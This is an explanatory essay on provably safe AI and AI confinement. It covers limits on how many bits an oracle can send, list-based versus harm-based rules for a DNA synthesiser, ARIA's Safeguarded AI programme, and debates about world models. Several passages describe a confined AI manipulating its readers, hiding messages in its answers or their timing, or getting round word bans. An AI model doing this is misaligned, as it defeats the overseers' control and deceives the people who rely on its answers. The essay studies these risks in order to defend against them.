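Yampolskiy once suggested letting a confined AI system answer only yes or no. A circuit could easily enforce a limit of 20 such answers a day, but at 20 bits a day, the system would take about 1,100 years to send a one-megabyte design for a vaccine. Raising the limit to a megabyte a day would make the system more useful, and compliance would still be decidable and just as easy to prove. However, the proof would rule out fewer kinds of harm, because a megabyte is enough for a computer virus or a great many fraudulent emails.

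If the system sends out programs for other people to run, the original problem returns, because somebody must judge what each program will do on a machine outside the boundary. The recipients could require a proof with every program. Recent progress with machine-written proofs suggests that a capable AI system might be able to supply one, but the proof could cover only rules that somebody has written down.

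How much usefulness a system loses when it is confined therefore varies enormously between tasks. An operator could ask a confined system to prove Goldbach's conjecture, give its answer to a trusted proof checker, and release only the checker's verdict. If the checker accepted the proof, mathematicians would learn from a single bit that the conjecture is true. An agent that manages a company's computers would be useless with such a narrow boundary, since it has to install software, change settings and send messages all day, and the same actions can do serious damage.

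## A DNA synthesiser with proven limits: can harm be specified?

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA strands from a sequence the user enters. Researchers use these machines to study genes and develop medicines, but somebody could also use one to help make a dangerous virus. Supporters and critics of provably safe AI both use the synthesiser as an example but disagree about what anyone could prove about it.

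The dispute is mainly about the third step to containment, whether the specification captures what people want to prevent. Suppose an AI system can send orders to a synthesiser, and a circuit checks each order first. Engineers might try to prove either of these rules:

- *List rule:* the machine never makes a sequence on list L.
- *Harm rule:* the machine never makes anything harmful.

The list rule concerns only the order and a fixed list, so engineers can write it as a formula and prove that the design obeys it. The harm rule also concerns what a sequence does after it leaves the machine, so proving it would require a theory that connects every possible sequence to its effects on living things.

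### A toy list check

Imagine a machine that accepts orders of three letters, each of them W, X, Y or Z. The letters are arbitrary and don't stand for the chemical units of DNA. There are 4³ = 64 possible orders, and list L contains two of them, WXY and ZZX. The circuit compares each order with both entries and starts the machine only if neither matches. The specification, for every order o, is:

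*if the machine makes o, then o ≠ WXY and o ≠ ZZX.*

An SMT solver can prove this immediately for any order an AI system might send.

Now suppose that three of the 64 products are harmful: the two on the list and YYW, which nobody has yet recognised as harmful.

| Order | On list L? | Harmful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXY | yes | yes | refused |
| ZZX | yes | yes | refused |
| YYW | no | yes | made |
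| XWZ | no | no | made |

The machine makes YYW even though the circuit and the proof are both correct. The gap is in the specification, which contains nothing to distinguish YYW from the harmless XWZ, so no solver could have found the problem.

An engineer could add the condition "o is not harmful", but the solver would need a definition of "harmful". If the engineer defines it as "on list L", the solver will prove the harm rule immediately. The proof will show only that o is not on list L, so calling it a harm rule is misleading.

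A list of permitted orders protects better against unknown dangers. If a safety board approves ten harmless orders and the machine makes only those, it refuses YYW even though nobody knows that YYW is harmful. It also refuses 51 harmless orders. Like the program inspections in the previous section, this check can be sound without being complete. But it is sound only if the board never approves a harmful order. That depends on the board's knowledge of biology, which the proof doesn't cover.

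A strand of real DNA 100 units long has 4^100 possible sequences, about 1.6 × 10^60, so a board could approve only a tiny fraction of them. This would be fine for a laboratory that always orders the same few sequences, but it would slow down research that needs new ones.

### The case for proving what can be proved

Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses an AI system to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They want proofs to stop such a plan at several points, including the design software, the GPUs that run it and the synthesiser.

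Tegmark and Omohundro don't think anyone has to define harm before starting. Long before tackling a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct", engineers could prove that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They would begin by securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs and the factories that make them. Each secured system would reduce the damage an AI system could do, even without a general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument, and list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the useful projects that need no complex specification.

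Their larger proposal, guaranteed safe AI, goes well beyond lists. As described in the first section, a verifier checks an AI system's output against a world model and a specification. The guarantee can be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. In their DNA example, the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the risk from each sequence must stay below a conservative limit. The same paper therefore contains both the list rule and something close to the harm rule, which partly explains why the two sides often argue about different rules.

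There are good arguments for the more ambitious version. A world model doesn't have to be exact. If nobody can predict how a person will behave, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification for every one. Engineers have also made dangerous structures much safer by understanding them better. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. They add that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

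Uncertainty about the world model can be part of the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least

*(1 − ε)^n*

With an ε of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, this is only about 37 percent. To reach 99.9 percent, ε would have to be about one in a million. Somebody would also have to justify the value of ε, and for a new kind of DNA sequence there may be no relevant data.

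Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. This doesn't quite follow. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can avoid plans with uncertain results, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the specification permits, including actions whose effects are very hard to predict.

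### What became of the programme

Dalrymple pursued these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, whose Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper" that checks each proposed action.

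In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because AI systems had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive without it. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

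In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in 2027. Its long list of possible applications includes medical devices and bioreactors, but not DNA synthesis.

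These changes came from the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not from a failed attempt to build a world model, so they aren't evidence that the original idea was wrong. But the programme has moved towards software, where specifications are easier to write. It also treats specifications as a weak point. Ammann expects that as proofs grow, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, so the programme is developing better ways for people to inspect both.

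### Known physics and unknown biology

Andrew Dickson, who criticised both papers in detail in 2024, makes much the same point as Cohn, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one estimate he cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk in a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the other 80 percent.

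Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of the basic laws that govern everyday conditions on Earth, and that engineers have good simplified models for their own fields. He also pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate a system's future. His example is a weight on an ideal spring, which obeys

*½mv² + ½kx² = E*

where m is the mass, v the speed, k the spring's stiffness, x the distance from the resting position and E the total energy, which never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. This limits the weight's movement forever, without anyone calculating its path.

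That answer works well for devices that engineers can design to be predictable, such as the lock on a synthesiser. It helps much less with the harm rule, because nobody knows of a similar quantity that limits what a DNA sequence can do to a person.

Dickson's next two objections are that biology is too complex to model and that nobody could collect the starting data. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can last for years. Researchers at Google produced 1,400 terabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts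 about human cells.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software testing tool and likes formal verification. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That is obviously not a careful forecast, but biologists do lack knowledge that such a proof would need. He estimates that scientists can't identify roughly 40 percent of the RNA in the human body.

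Omohundro told both critics, in similar terms, that he had never proposed a machine that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would decide that, and the synthesiser would make only sequences the board had listed or digitally signed. The proof would show that no person or AI system could make the machine do anything else.

This answers the objections about complexity and data, because proving the list rule requires no biology. But it gives up the harm rule, which the critics had good reason to think Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to prove. In their 2023 paper, the two wrote that AI design software would refuse to make designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

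Ammann has defended a position between the two rules. She argues that a checker could rule out infection by refusing every sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. The checker wouldn't need to predict how ill a virus would make someone, though it would also block some useful gene therapies. Such a rule could stop a virus that nobody had thought to list. But its proof would depend on a model of protein interactions that never missed a dangerous one, and the rule would cover only one kind of harm.

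### Gatekeepers and world models

Hatfield-Dodds has two more general objections. One is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Omohundro agreed that verifying such a network directly is impractical, and said the proofs would concern a gatekeeper instead. The network could compute anything, but would have to supply a proof with each proposed action. This answers the objection, and Moon and Varshney's framework shows that people can prove things about a boundary without analysing the AI system behind it.

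Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because anyone who doubted that the AI system was safe would now have to be convinced that the world model matches reality. He would prefer to spend the effort on identifying specific threats and asking how each could happen. Omohundro replied that every engineering discipline relies on simplified models, as when chip designers follow rules that make their circuits behave reliably. This only partly answers the objection. Chip designers can test their rules on huge numbers of similar chips, and Rowhammer still surprised them. Nobody could safely test a world model of dangerous viruses this way.

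In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and the machine-written proof of the xv6 kernel suggests that this was roughly right. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. That doubt remains, because a proof checker can confirm each step of an argument but not whether a biological model is accurate.

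### An AI system that only answers questions

An operator could try to avoid these difficulties by disconnecting the AI system from every machine and letting it communicate only through text on a screen. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) uses the term "oracle AI" for a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who read its answers.

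Lampson's confinement problem is similar, except that the customer trusts the program's answer and worries that the program will also pass private data to its owner. His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. For less restrictive cases he proposed "masking", in which the customer controls what the program puts into every channel that an outsider could observe. Neither remedy limits what the program tells the customer, and an oracle can harm the customer through the same answer that makes it useful.

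Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot that must never give harmful advice as an example of a very difficult specification. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The operator could instead forbid advice that the AI system believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A simple substitute, such as a ban on certain words, might work until a capable system looked for harmful answers that avoid those words.

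Dickson adds that a genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, and that a chatbot's developer can't know where a reply will end up. The two sides largely agree here. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended.

### Limiting what an answer can carry

Engineers can, however, prove a limit on the amount of text that leaves. Suppose a circuit enforces this rule:

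*text leaves only at ten fixed times each day, with at most 200 characters each time, from a set of 64.*

The number of possible answers at each release, including an empty one, is

*1 + 64 + 64² + … + 64^200 ≈ 1.016 × 64^200*

Since 64 is 2^6, this is about 2^1,200, so each answer carries at most about 1,200 bits. Ten answers a day carry at most about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. The limit comes from counting the possible messages, so it holds however capable the AI system is. The rule is a safety property, and the circuit needs only a clock and a character counter to enforce it.

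The answers must come at fixed times because timing can also carry information. If the AI system could choose the millisecond at which an answer appeared, it would have 86.4 million choices each day, enough to encode about 26.4 bits. Ten answers could then carry up to about 264 extra bits. As with seL4, the proof would still cover only the channels in the design model.

Ammann suggests a stricter method, which limits how much of the answer the AI system can choose. The operator asks a question that has exactly one correct answer, and releases the answer only with a proof that it is correct and unique. For example, the operator could ask for the prime factors of a 600-digit number in increasing order. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list, and a checker can confirm that the factors are prime and that their product is the original number. The answer may contain hundreds of digits,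 but the AI system can't hide a message in them. If the answer appears at a fixed time, the system chooses only whether to answer or decline, which conveys one bit of information.

Ammann would also allow questions with a limited number of acceptable answers. If there are 1,000 acceptable answers and the AI system can also decline, its choice carries at most log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 10. But most of what people want from an AI system, such as an explanation or a plan, has an enormous number of acceptable versions.

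A unique answer can still do harm. If the 600-digit number came from somebody's encryption key, its factors would let anyone who saw them decrypt that person's messages. The harm would come from the operator's choice of question, because the AI system had only one correct answer and couldn't have chosen a more harmful one.

### What readers do with an answer

The length of a text is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A false instruction to an engineer at a power station can fit in two hundred characters. Even a one-bit answer can be fatal if a doctor asks whether a drug is safe for a patient and acts on a false "yes".

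Users can also give an oracle abilities that its operator tried to withhold. Hatfield-Dodds describes a user who asks for the best next action as a list of commands for a robot. If a simple program runs the commands, reports the result and asks again, the system that only answered questions becomes an agent. Omohundro responds that the robot should refuse any command that lacks a proof of compliance with the robot's rules. That would help keep a robot inside a marked area, but it wouldn't stop a person from following bad advice.

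A proof that an answer leads to no harm would need a world model that includes the answer's readers. Dalrymple and colleagues would represent readers by a set of possible behaviours and require the answer to be safe under every behaviour in the set. If the set includes misusing information or following any instruction, the verifier will reject almost every useful answer. If the operator leaves those behaviours out, the proof assumes that readers will behave sensibly, and an AI system that is good at manipulation could make that assumption false.

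The assumption is more reasonable when readers have less freedom. Suppose a factory lets its technicians use the AI system's answer only to decide which of five approved repairs to try first. If they follow the rule, a misleading answer can waste their time but can't lead to a repair that isn't on the list. As with the synthesiser, somebody must already have judged that everything on the list is safe, which here means safe in any order.
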